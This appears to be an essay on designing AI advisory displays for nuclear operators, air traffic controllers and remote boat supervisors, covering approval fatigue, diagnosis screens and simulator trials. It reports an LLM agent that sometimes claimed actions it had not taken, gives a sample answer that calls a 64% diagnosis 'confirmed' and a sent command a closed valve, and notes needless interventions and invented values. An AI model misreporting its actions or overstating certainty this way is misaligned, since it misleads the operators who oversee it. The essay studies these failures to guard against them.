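A check works only if the operator has time to make it. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to give that time to people who supervise uncrewed boats from shore. After an alert, a model that can read images picks one of up to 15 short, pre-approved paths or tells the boat to stay where it is. The boat carries out this cautious move slowly until a person takes over with a joystick, which they can do at any time.

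The researchers tested the handover in a harbour with five participants in five runs. Three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. The hazard was a flag that warns of divers. The researchers triggered the alert manually, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose. All five participants took over safely and docked the boat.

Several of the five participants weren't sure whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. They also found its text too long to read at that moment, and those watching the camera often missed details on the map. Because the test had only five people and one scenario, we can learn very little from the safe outcomes about how often a takeover would fail. The confusion is more informative, because a problem that several of five people have in an easy test will probably occur in real use.

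The fixed list of paths limited the harm the model could do, but it didn't make the model choose well. In a separate test on 40 harbour scenes, the best model picked a path that human raters found acceptable in 68% of cases, compared with 45% for always staying put.

The manoeuvre doesn't transfer to either setting, because a reactor already has an automatic trip that needs no language model and an aircraft can't stop and wait. But operators and controllers still need to know who is in control. An assistant's screen in a nuclear control room should therefore carry a permanent label such as "ADVICE ONLY. Nothing has been sent to the plant", and an air traffic tool needs an equivalent.

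### When confirmations become automatic

The main objection to these checks is that people stop thinking about them. An operator who has clicked "Confirm" on 49 correct answers will probably click it again on a wrong one. Every click also wastes time in an emergency.

Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, already have this problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. These reports can't show how often approval works, but they show how people avoid checks that are too frequent and give too little information.

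According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argues that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. These companies sell agents and gain from fewer interruptions, but their view fits the experiment in which students rejected fewer and fewer dangerous phone apps over three weeks.

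The objection holds for frequent confirmations but is weaker against rare ones. Limiting the assistant's authority is one way to make confirmations rare. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that its coding agent asked for approval 84% less often when it could act freely inside a closed-off area of the computer, and adds that this is safe only if someone has set the boundary correctly. A read-only assistant likewise needs no permission to search a document. If a crew asks 25 questions a day and only one in ten leads to work on safety equipment, the crew faces two or three required checks a day instead of 25.

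The timing of checks also matters. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it. A check that catches an early mistake can save more time than it takes, for instance by stopping a planner from building a week's maintenance schedule around the wrong pump.

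The remaining checks should ask for something that the operator can't supply without looking. An operator can click "Confirm" without checking anything, but has to read the instrument to enter the level on channel 2. The software can then compare the entry with the value in the advice. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", mixing good and bad advice at random to keep operators active. This would deliberately add errors in a working plant, but it could be useful in a simulator, where instructors can reveal each false answer immediately afterwards.

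Checks must not slow the response to an emergency, so they may delay the assistant's advice but never the operator's use of the controls. An operator who decides to trip the reactor must be able to do it at once, even if a check on the assistant's screen is unfinished. If there isn't time to check the advice, the crew follows its emergency procedure without it.

### Required, optional or absent

Designers can use the rule for when checking is worthwhile to sort these cases in advance. They should sort them by type of decision rather than leave the sorting to the model, because a model that is wrong about a pump may also be wrong about how much the pump matters.

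| Check | When | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Required | A mistake could do serious or lasting harm, and there are minutes to spare | Taking a safety pump out of service; treating an alarm as false |
| Optional | A mistake is easy to reverse, or a later step will catch it | Searching past events; drafting a shift summary |
| Absent | The operator is following established practice without the tool, or has only seconds | Tripping the reactor; turning converging aircraft |

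Treating an alarm as false belongs in the first row even though the operator then does nothing. A check attached to a valve or a switch appears only when the operator uses that control, so it would not catch wrong advice to ignore an alarm. The assistant's screen should therefore prompt operators for their own reading of the instruments whenever it shows advice that a warning can be ignored.

Under the last row, an operator may not accept unchecked advice in a hurry. This has to be settled before the shift begins, in the rules about what to delegate to a tool. The plant can record how long each required check takes. If a check that used to take operators 30 seconds starts taking two, they have probably stopped looking, and another confirmation won't help.

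## A display for abnormal events at a nuclear plant

Cho and Lee (2026), of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, have designed a screen that combines many of the parts described so far. Their paper, *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, deals with abnormal events, such as a leaking valve or a failed pump, which go beyond routine work but aren't yet emergencies. The crew has to work out what has gone wrong and open the right abnormal operating procedure. A large Korean reactor has about a hundred of these procedures, and the same alarm can occur in several different events.

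AI models supply the diagnosis and related information. Cho and Lee don't describe any of these models as language models, and the screen has no chat window. Their work builds on research that uses models to sort plant data into a fixed set of known events.

### Following a fault across the screen

Suppose a relief valve on the pressurizer starts to leak at 14:00. The pressurizer is a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling, and the relief valve lets steam out into a second tank if the pressure gets too high. The leak makes the pressure fall slowly, and an alarm goes off at 14:05. A button for the diagnosis screen lights up on the operator's normal display, and the operator presses it. With invented values, the screen might contain this:

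| Item | In the example | When the operator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Pressurizer pressure low | Always |
| Top diagnosis | "AOP-12: relief valve leak", in a yellow panel | Always |
| Candidates with confidence | Relief valve leak 64%, spray valve stuck open 27%, failed pressure sensor 9% | On request |
| Time left before automatic shutdown | 15 minutes, colour-coded | Always on the final screen |
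| Contributing systems | Plant diagram with the pressurizer in red and the relief tank in orange | Always on the final screen |
| Entry conditions of the procedure | Pressure low: TRUE. Discharge pipe hot: TRUE. Relief tank pressure high: FALSE | Always |
| Sensor validation | Relief tank pressure sensor faulty, in grey | Only when there is a fault |
| Readings and trends | Pressure over the past hour | On request |

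The operator can select another candidate, and the rest of the screen changes to match it. A button beside the diagnosis opens the procedure.

Cho and Lee treat two of these items inconsistently. Their analysis of what operators need lists the time left and the contributing systems as details to show on request, but their final layout gives each a permanent panel. A permanent panel is better for the time left, because a busy operator may not think to ask for it.

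They don't give a formula for the time left. A simple one is

time left = (present pressure − pressure that trips the reactor) ÷ rate of fall.

If the pressure is 14.8 megapascals and falling by 0.1 a minute, and the trip is at 13.3, the operator has 15 minutes before the trip. If the leak widens and the pressure falls twice as fast, the operator has seven and a half. The panel should therefore show "15 min at the present rate".

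The third entry condition in the example is misleading. The tank's pressure reads low because its sensor has failed, but an operator who looks only at the table will take FALSE as evidence against a leak. Cho and Lee put sensor faults in the same panel as the entry conditions, which helps, but their table has only two values. It needs a third, "UNKNOWN", for any condition that depends on a faulty sensor. The panel should also show when the software last checked the sensors, so that operators don't assume the sensors are working when the checks have stopped.

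### The decision ladder

The design draws on the decision ladder, a description by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen of the steps between an alert and an action. Rasmussen (1974), in *The human data processor as a system component*, developed an early version partly from records of operators starting up a power plant. In slightly simplified form, the operator

1. notices that something needs attention
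2. observes the plant ("What's going on?")
3. identifies the state that lies behind the observations
4. works out the consequences and decides which goal matters most
5. chooses a task that will bring the plant to the desired state
6. plans the procedure and carries it out.

A novice has to take every step, but trained operators skip many of them because they stop to reason only when they feel uncertain. Rasmussen found that highly trained operators guessed the state of the plant and then looked at the panel just to check whether they were right. This is very fast, but it makes them likely to miss anything they weren't expecting.

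Cho and Lee's display supports the steps up to choosing a procedure and leaves the response to a separate module. It shows the diagnosis first, then the time left, the systems involved and the evidence for checking the diagnosis. This layout keeps everything in one place but reverses part of the ladder, because the operator sees a conclusion before making any observations. Trained people already tend to jump to conclusions, and stating the diagnosis confidently in a yellow panel encourages this.

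Rasmussen recommended the opposite for rare and critical events. He wanted displays to make operators uncertain so that they would stop and think. He also argued against software that offers cautious hypotheses for the operator to weigh, because many would be trivial or too conservative. He preferred to help operators quickly test the explanation they already had. His objection applies only partly here, because Cho and Lee attach a confidence level to each candidate and don't put the most dangerous one first. Fault diagnosis has also improved a great deal since 1974.

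Two small changes would bring the screen closer to his advice. The first is to show the second candidate without a click whenever it is a serious rival, as it is at 27%. The operator currently sees only one diagnosis until selecting it, although Cho and Lee present their design as an alternative to a single diagnosis. Designers could use a method such as conformal prediction to set how many candidates to show. The second change, which is reasonable with 15 minutes left but not with two, is to let the operator choose a candidate from the list before the software reveals its own choice.

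The time panel's early position fits Rasmussen's account. He distinguished finding out what is wrong, which the operator needs to know to keep the plant safe, from finding out why, which can often wait. In the example, the pressurizer's electric heaters can slow the fall in pressure whether the relief valve is leaking or the spray valve is stuck, so an operator with little time left can work on the pressure first and diagnose the cause afterwards.

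### The light at Three Mile Island

The example resembles the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened as intended but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, so the crew believed the valve had closed. But the light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

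Other instruments could have exposed the leak. The following month, the NRC told plants in *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) to prepare procedures listing signs of such a leak, including the temperature of the valve's discharge pipe and the temperature or pressure of the tank it empties into. The crew had seen high temperatures in the pipe but blamed them on a valve leak that predated the accident.

A display for abnormal events should therefore never turn a command into a statement about the plant. It should show "Close command sent 14:02. Position not measured" instead of the shorter "Relief valve closed", because only the longer message is true. The data that the diagnostic models receive should follow the same rule. If the command is labeled "valve position", their diagnosis will contain the same mistake, and the operator will not be able to see where it came from.

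### A design without a test

Cho and Lee write that their layout reduces mental effort and supports faster, more accurate judgement, but they haven't yet tested it with operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure response time, diagnostic accuracy and how well operators understand the situation.

Older US systems are further along. Idaho National Laboratory ran two studies with three licensed crews on an operator support system that works with PRO-AID, Argonne's fault-finding software. Three crews are enough to reveal confusing labels and missing information, but too few to show that a display prevents rare errors. *Development of an Advanced Integrated Operations Concept for Hybrid Control Rooms* (Kovesdi, Mohon and colleagues, 2020) describes another Idaho design, which recommends a diagnosis and takes the operator to the matching procedure. This saves the operator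 from searching for the procedure, but it opens the wrong one if the diagnosis is wrong.

The diagnostic models are a separate source of risk. Cho and Lee warn that they can behave unpredictably in events unlike their training data, perform poorly when instruments are faulty, and do worse in a real plant than in the simulator used to train them. Many such models divide a total probability of 100% among the events in their training data. If two valves fail together and the training data never included that combination, the screen may still show a familiar diagnosis at 64%.

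The entry conditions are the best defence against this, provided that ordinary software compares the readings with the limits in the procedure. If most of the conditions for every candidate are not met, the yellow panel should change to "No known event matches". Without this message, the operator has to notice the mismatch without help.

### How much could a language model do?

A language model could probably do more than explain this screen. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested language models as supervisors of a simulated chemical plant in 13 scenarios, each run three times. The models received a summary of the plant's condition and could change settings within limits or switch on protective functions engineers had already built. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 runs, while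 the basic control system alone failed in 15. The model also named the true cause in those 15.

This result is strong enough to rule out the argument that language models are simply too unreliable for diagnosis, but not to justify relying on one for diagnosis in a reactor. The 15 runs covered only five scenarios, and Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave it at any point in the run, so the first answer an operator saw might have been wrong. A fixed table of rules also kept the plant within its limits, although it found the cause in only two of the 15 runs. Across all four model configurations, the models intervened in 42 of 60 runs that needed no intervention. Only one of these interventions shut down the plant, but a crew would soon stop paying attention to an adviser that recommended needless action so often. Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators.

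Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute went further and built an agent that could consult documents, call a prediction program and send commands to a simulated reactor. In one experiment in their paper, *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, the agent dealt with an abnormal concentration of boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. In another, it wrote a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. According to the paper's summary, the agent could carry out commands and adjust operating settings, but the summary includes no success rate.

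Related experiments from the same institute give numbers:

| Experiment | Task in the simulator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Kim and Yu (2025), *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* | Heat up the reactor, ten runs each by the agent and a human | The agent was 7.15% faster and its times varied less |
| Han, Yu and Kim (2025), *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection* | Correct a control rod that was too low, or power that was too high, after human approval | 10 of 10 for each |
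| Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* | Trip and restart the reactor in 26 steps, 100 runs per design | Completion rate of 66.12% with one agent and 78.46% with three |

The perfect scores come from two simple events that an operator created by hand. Ten successes in ten runs are also compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. The long restart is more informative. Most of its errors came in the second half, when the reactor was approaching a chain reaction and then raising power. The single agent tended to lose track of limits it had looked up earlier. In the other design, one agent could reject another's plan, which stopped some errors but sometimes left the group stuck.

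The completion rates are hard to interpret, because 66.12% can't be a share of 100 runs. Cha and colleagues may have averaged the share of steps completed in each run, in which case we don't know how many restarts fully succeeded. They used GPT-4o, and a current model would very likely do better.

Two weaknesses concern the interface more than the model. Lee, Kim and Yu found that their agent occasionally reported actions it hadn't taken, such as checking a reading or changing a value. Such reports could mislead operators as the indicator light at Three Mile Island did when it suggested that an open valve had closed. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their later agent had no separate step for rereading the instruments to confirm that an action had worked. A newer model may make fewer false reports, but the screen should still show an action as done only when an instrument confirms it.

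### Adding a language model to the display

On Cho and Lee's screen, a language model would be most useful for questions the panels don't answer directly. It could explain why the spray valve is the second candidate, find the procedure step that distinguishes the two faults, or answer a follow-up question about a trend.

The model should not change the order of the candidates or their confidence levels, calculate the time left, or decide whether a sensor is working or an entry condition is true. Other software does these jobs, and engineers can test it separately. If the model suggests a fault that isn't on the list, the screen can show it apart from the others, labeled "Suggested by the language model. Not diagnosed".

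The model also shouldn't write procedure steps. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean agent that sensibly checks each step for feasibility and safety before carrying it out. But when a step fails a check and the manual offers no alternative, a language model generates one, and another language model does part of the safety check on it. In that case, an advisory screen should instead show "No written step found", followed by the name of the person to call.

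A plant can't rely on what the model has learned in training, either. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested a model small enough to run on one workstation without a network connection, since many plants can't send their data outside. They used 14 past papers from the US exam on reactor fundamentals, which has a pass mark of 80%. The model got 52% of the questions right and passed none of the papers. With extra training and a search of reference handbooks, it passed eight. Larger models may do much better, but the exam leaves out emergency procedures, technical specifications and site-specific rules, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model knows the procedure for a particular valve.

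The model should therefore receive the procedure's text and values that other software has already calculated. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the summary listed the product quality target beside the measured value, and the model ignored the gap in all three runs. When the summary stated the gap as a number, the model corrected it every time. For the leaking valve, the software should give the model "1.5 megapascals above the trip, 15 minutes at the present rate".

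### A good answer and a bad one

Suppose the operator asks at 14:10, "Could this be the spray valve instead?" A good answer might be:

"A stuck spray valve is possible, and the diagnosis software gives it a 27% probability. However, the relief valve's discharge pipe has warmed from 48 to 112 °C since 14:00, which a stuck spray valve would not explain. Relief tank pressure has not been checked because the sensor is faulty. Checking the spray valve's measured position (AOP-12, revision 8, step 3) would help distinguish a stuck spray valve from a relief valve problem."

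A bad answer might be:

"No, the system has confirmed a leak in the relief valve. The valve has now been closed, so pressure should recover shortly. You can continue with AOP-12."

The bad answer is shorter and easier to read, which is part of the problem. It reports 64% as "confirmed" and a command to close a valve as a closed valve. It predicts a recovery although the pressure is still falling, and it does not mention the failed sensor. An operator who believes it will stop looking at the pressure, the one reading that would show the answer is wrong.

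The good answer gives the operator a check that doesn't depend on the model. It also includes how much the pipe has warmed and since when, so the operator can tell a new leak from an old one, which the crew at Three Mile Island could not do. The answer takes about 15 seconds to read, which is acceptable when the crew has ten minutes or more. With two minutes left, the screen should show only the answer's last sentence, and the crew shouldn't wait for it before acting on the falling pressure.

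## Advice for air traffic controllers and traffic managers

How much an air traffic interface shows, and how much checking it requires, should depend on the time available. A nuclear plant crew with ten minutes to spare has time for an answer that takes 15 seconds to read. In those 15 seconds, two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each get four nautical miles closer, which is most of the five-mile minimum separation. A traffic manager planning the evening's arrivals could read the same answer several times without harm.

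| Time to decide | Typical work | Text | Explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about two minutes | Turning converging aircraft | One line beside the aircraft on the radar display | The other aircraft and the predicted distance | A look at the radar, with no typing |
| Several minutes | Agreeing a handover with the next sector | A few short lines | What changes, and when | Accept or reject |
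| Hours | Rerouting flights or holding them on the ground | A paragraph with sources and alternatives | Forecasts and assumptions | Open the forecast, and ask a second person to check it independently |

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* that tower controllers need extremely concise explanations, while controllers of aircraft between airports have more time to plan and can use more detail.

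### How controllers judge the tools they have

Controllers in the UK already use software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two UK operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators and talked to 12 controllers. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts the tool flagged "were never conflicts", so controllers had to get good at weeding them out. Another thought the tool was right 90% of the time and took care in situations where it had been wrong before.

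Procter and Rouncefield call these areas of higher and lower reliability the tool's "trust contours". Controllers learn them through experience and from colleagues on the same watch, the team that shares a shift pattern. Procter and Rouncefield's follow-up, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), adds that controllers compare one tool with another and are trained never to rely solely on a tool. An imperfect tool can therefore be useful, provided controllers know where it goes wrong.

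A language model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, and an update can change which questions it gets wrong. An air traffic agency should therefore keep one version in service until it has tested the next, and tell each watch which known weaknesses have changed.

The fieldwork shows how controllers decide when to trust a tool, but it doesn't measure how often those decisions are right. A controller who has learned to dismiss half the alerts may also dismiss a real one.

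### What the language-model prototypes did

The developers of ChatATC, a prototype for traffic managers, trained it on more than 80,000 records of ground delay programmes from 2000 to 2023, according to *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026). These programmes hold flights at their departure airports when the destination can't take them all. The developers chose planning work that wasn't safety-critical, which is a sensible place to start. But old records describe what managers did but not whether it was the best choice, so an answer based on them should show how many past programmes it draws on and their dates.

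Researchers at Delft University of Technology built language-model agents that resolved conflicts in simulated traffic without human intervention. That is evidence of what a model can do, but not of how a controller would handle its advice.

Ghazanfari and colleagues had nine models play the controller in a transcript of a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. GPT-5.5, which wasn't one of the nine, rated a selection of their replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for using callsigns properly and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving a correct instruction. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 for correctness. A human expert who could see GPT-5.5's ratings rated 180 of the replies about a point higher, and also gave correctness the lowest ratings.

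Under the longest set of instructions, some models kept replying "Roger". In one case, a model failed to end radar service and hand the pilot over to Hayward. Replacing the model's earlier replies with the real controller's fixed this, but the models then invented details more often. The real controller had mentioned winds and pressure settings, so the models did too, with made-up values.

The models had no radar picture or live weather, so they often lacked the information needed to determine the right instruction. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would need the same data. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current models outside the control loop and using them for drafting routine transmissions, supporting training, or screening recordings.

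An interface should show advice as separate fields, such as aircraft, heading and reason, instead of a finished radio call, because fluent wording can discourage checking.

Language models can also turn radio speech into data. *Structured Command Extraction from Air Traffic Control Communications Using Large Language Models* (Mekerishvili, 2025) tested this on about 500 controller transmissions from a Dutch simulator. The software turns "climb flight level 240, turn left heading 270" into two records, each with the callsign, command, value and any condition. One use is to help the people who play pilots in controller training.

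Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, extracted items from transcripts typed by people with an F1 score of 0.95. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of real items that the model finds. The score fell to 0.86 on transcripts from a speech recogniser adapted to air traffic, which got 14.6% of words wrong. But few commands included a condition such as "after passing RIVER", so a model could miss most of the conditions and still score well.

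### Why an average score misleads

Suppose a controller says, "Good morning, ABC12, descend flight level 240", and a model gets one of the three parts wrong. It scores two out of three whether the mistake is in the greeting or the altitude, although of those two mistakes only the wrong altitude could bring two aircraft too close together.

Two papers from a group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore propose scores that reflect the consequences of errors. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) used ratings from five tower controllers in Beijing of how much each kind of information mattered. It gave a callsign a weight of 1.00 and a greeting 0.05. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India, and gave altitude a weight of 1.00.

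A weighted score divides the weight of the correct parts by the total weight. The second paper adds a harsher score, so that several easy parts can't make up for one dangerous mistake:

harsher score ≈ 0.00001^(weight of the wrong parts ÷ total weight).

With weights from both papers, the example gives:

| Wrong part | Unweighted | Weighted | Harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 67% | 98% | 76% |
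| Altitude | 67% | 51% | 0.4% |

Chang and colleagues tested eight models on 500 real transmissions, and also tried better prompts and extra training. These are some of the best results:

| Model | Unweighted | Weighted | Harsher | Whole instruction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, basic prompt | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with rules and examples | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 61% |
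| Qwen3-8B, with extra training | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 58% |

Weighting alone slightly raised the scores. They fell only when one serious mistake could make the whole instruction count as wrong, so the weights seem to matter less than not averaging scores within an instruction. An agency choosing a tool should ask how often it gets the whole instruction right, and which parts it gets wrong.

The scores in the last column are somewhat too harsh, because the test required exact matches and many models kept the correct heading but attached it to a neighbouring phrase. Still, the harsher score correlated better with controllers' ratings of 200 outputs than the unweighted score did (0.68 compared with 0.44).

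The second paper also tested whether models could judge pilots' readbacks. Of its 1,000 examples, 700 contained an error, so a program that rejected every readback would have been right 70% of the time. Without extra training or special prompts, six models were right 71 to 79% of the time. GPT-4o mini underestimated the danger in 46% of cases and Qwen-Plus in 5%, although they were about equally good at extracting instructions. Extra training raised three small models to 93 to 95%, but they still underestimated the danger in 6 to 8% of cases. Errors are much rarer on a real frequency, so a program that rejects readbacks too readily would constantly interrupt controllers with false alarms.

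Tests on clean text can also miss problems with speech. In the first paper, GPT-4o mini's weighted score fell from 0.45 on transcripts to 0.07 or less when general-purpose speech recognisers supplied the text, and none of the instructions came out fully right. Mekerishvili's adapted recogniser lost far less, so the recognisers, rather than the language model, may have caused much of the drop. The two Gemini models with the highest weighted scores took about 15 seconds per transmission, which is fast enough for reviewing recordings but too slow for separating aircraft.

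### Who does each task, and who can stop it

Controllers who accept help need to know which tasks the software has taken over. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) addresses this need for CODA, an assistant that follows set rules and isn't a language model. The team held three workshops in Toulouse in 2023 and 2024. The participants were eight instructors with more than 15 years' experience as controllers, three student controllers and two engineering students.

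CODA may take on only routine tasks, such as changing the code that identifies an aircraft on radar. A task qualifies if it has no immediate effect on separation, its consequences are limited, and the controller can see, interrupt and reverse it. Whether a task qualifies can change with the situation. CODA may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not with one that keeps two aircraft apart. The controller handles any flight in a suspected conflict.

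CODA has three modes:

| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | CODA takes no task |
| Proactive-Light | Offers to take a task | The task stays with the controller |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking a task | CODA takes the task |

The third mode is for periods of heavy demand when sensors also suggest that the controller is under strain. A controller is most likely to miss the announcement at these times, and CODA then treats silence as consent. Limiting this mode to routine tasks reduces the harm, but an assistant based on a language model should stick to the second mode, in which a missed message changes nothing.

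The display has one column for the controller and one for CODA. Each flight appears as a card in the column of whoever is responsible for it, and a proposed transfer appears between the columns. The team removed a third column, for unassigned tasks, after controllers objected to it. Controllers also wanted a symbol on the radar display beside any value CODA had changed.

The prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto a transfer. They called this much too short and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until CODA had started it, and to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because that is roughly how far ahead they plan. They said three minutes was uncomfortable. These figures come from the last workshop, which only two experienced controllers attended, so the figures are starting points for simulator tests.

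In one study, controllers didn't want long explanations. Messages should be short and cover what changed, which flight is affected, why it is happening now, what will happen next and what the controller can do. Further detail should appear only on request. For tiredness, they wanted only the word "FATIGUE". One comment was, "You don't want to lose time by checking." The study produced design requirements but did not measure whether the display improves controllers' work.

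### When a picture explains the advice

Cartocci and colleagues tested a more detailed explanation with 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. Software tried many routes for aircraft in conflict and proposed the best solution. A plain display showed the new routes, the order of the instructions and the minimum distance between the aircraft. A heatmap also showed in green where each aircraft could safely go and in red where it would come within seven nautical miles of another.

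Brain activity suggested a lower workload with the heatmap, and participants said they were more willing to use the tool with it. Both differences were barely statistically significant, and the analysis used only one scenario per display. In interviews, the experienced controllers preferred the plain display and warned that the heatmap could hide important information. Students generally preferred the heatmap. Participants thought it would be more useful for training and planning than for live control.

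Lower workload could mean that the heatmap made the solution easier to understand, or that people examined the solution less closely. None of these measures shows whether a controller would reject a bad solution. The heatmap also isn't an independent check on the proposal, because the same search produced both. For live control, the plain display is the better default, with the heatmap available on request.

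The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested DIRC, a digital controller that can take on some tasks independently. *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations, DIRC and human controllers together handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum. DLR also found that trust depends on training, gradual introduction of new functions, and clear information about what the AI can and can't do.

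The extra capacity creates a problem if DIRC fails. If the pair is handling 50 aircraft an hour in a sector with a limit of 40, the human would suddenly face ten more than the limit. The agency would need a way to reduce incoming traffic quickly, and controllers would need enough practice to take over. According to Procter and Rouncefield, UK controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified.

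### A heading with an expiry time

Suppose ABC12 is flying east at flight level 350. XYZ34 is climbing through that level in the opposite direction, one nautical mile to the north, and the two will pass at 14:36:00. Conventional software proposes a turn:

| Item | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Proposal | ABC12: turn right, heading 110 |
| Reason | XYZ34 passes 1 mile away at 14:36. With the turn: 7 miles |
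| Aircraft considered | 6 checked until 14:41. None closer than 7 miles |
| Missing data | NOT CHECKED: storms to the south. No update since 14:19 |
| Expires | 14:33:15 |

The expiry time follows from the geometry. ABC12 needs six more miles of sideways distance, flies eight miles a minute and turns by 20°:

time needed = 6 ÷ (8 × sin 20°) ≈ 2.2 minutes.

The radio call, the pilot's readback and the start of the turn take about another 30 seconds, so the controller has to begin speaking by about 14:33:15. If the controller gives the same instruction a minute later, the aircraft will pass about 4.4 miles apart, less than the required five, even though the advice would look just as convincing.

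The controller should see the proposal, the other aircraft and the expiry time beside ABC12 on the radar display. A short storm warning should also appear there, since the turn leads towards the unchecked area. The rest can appear on request. With a minute to spare, the controller can ask the pilot about the weather. The controller may also have a simpler solution, such as stopping XYZ34's climb at flight level 340.

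When the time runs out, the screen should mark the proposal as expired and leave the traffic to the controller. The screen shouldn't silently replace one heading with another, because the controller may be reading the first one aloud. The proposal should also expire early if XYZ34 stops climbing or another aircraft enters the area.

Advice to a traffic manager also needs an expiry time, even when it concerns a flight that leaves in three hours. A reroute based on the 15:00 weather forecast should expire when the 16:00 forecast arrives, unless the software rechecks it and finds it still valid. By then the manager may have sent the reroute to several facilities, so the expiry notice has to reach all of them.

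## Testing and approving the interface

An air traffic agency could run thousands of recorded conflicts through the software that proposed ABC12's turn and still not know whether controllers would notice that the advice had expired. Whether they notice depends on the wording of the expiry notice, its place on the radar display and how busy the controller is. Testers therefore have to measure how the operator, interface and model perform together.

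A model's own score can be a poor guide to this, as Goh and colleagues' trial with doctors showed. Idaho National Laboratory had a similar experience with MIRACLE, a small language model that finds and summarises documents in the NRC's public library. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) reports, without giving figures, that a system can do well on standard automatic measures and still show shortcomings when people use it.

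### Tests at four stages

GAINE adapts GONUKE, a 2015 guideline that sets out 12 kinds of evaluation for a control room, from the first plans through years of operation. The NRC's review model relies almost entirely on one of them, a trial of the finished control room with its crew.

Boring and colleagues divide the work for language models into four stages. At each stage, testers ask whether the developers built the system correctly, whether it works as intended and how it compares with other versions. They answer each question with one automatic test and one test by people, which makes 24 tests in all. The table gives one example of each type for an assistant that answers questions about procedures.

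| Stage | Automatic test | Test by people |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Does every document have a plant name and revision number? | Do engineers agree that these documents are in force? |
| Development | How many of 1,000 prepared questions does the model answer correctly? | Which of two models' answers do experts rate higher? |
| Deployment | Do the links, access limits and refusals work in the finished system? | Do crews make better decisions with the assistant than without it? |
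| Monitoring | Does the assistant still pass the same questions? | Do crews still check its answers? |

Later tests may not catch an early mistake. At Farley, the wrong design pressure came from a generic template, which an engineer could have labelled at the data stage. A test that only compared answers with their sources would have passed the wrong pressure because it matched the template.

Idaho is digitising records from 52 historic research reactors. Many of the records predate standard categories, so experts must sort them before software can check them.

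A low-risk tool doesn't need all 24 tests. GAINE helps developers choose the kind of test, but it doesn't yet supply specific measures or pass marks. Boring and colleagues also leave usability largely to future guidance, and their MIRACLE example stops before the monitoring stage. A plant therefore has to design its own trial with crews, the most important test of an interface.

### A simulator trial

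Suppose 12 licensed crews each work through 12 scenarios in a plant's training simulator, six with the assistant and six without. Half the crews start with the assistant, and each scenario appears equally often with and without it, so that neither practice nor an easy scenario favours one condition. Some scenarios contain no fault, so that testers can measure how often the assistant raises needless concerns.

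Each crew sees about 60 answers from the assistant. The testers have made two of them wrong and two incomplete, and have placed each at a decision where they know the right answer. One such decision is how long a safety pump may stay out of service:

| Condition | What the crew sees | What the testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | The technical specifications | How well crews do alone |
| Correct answer | "72 hours", with the right page | How much the tool helps, and whether crews reject good advice |
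| Wrong answer | "7 days", with the page for a different pump | Whether crews follow it |
| Incomplete answer | "72 hours", without the condition that the other pump must be working | Whether crews notice the gap |

The testers then record:

- whether anyone identifies the error before the crew acts, and what gave it away
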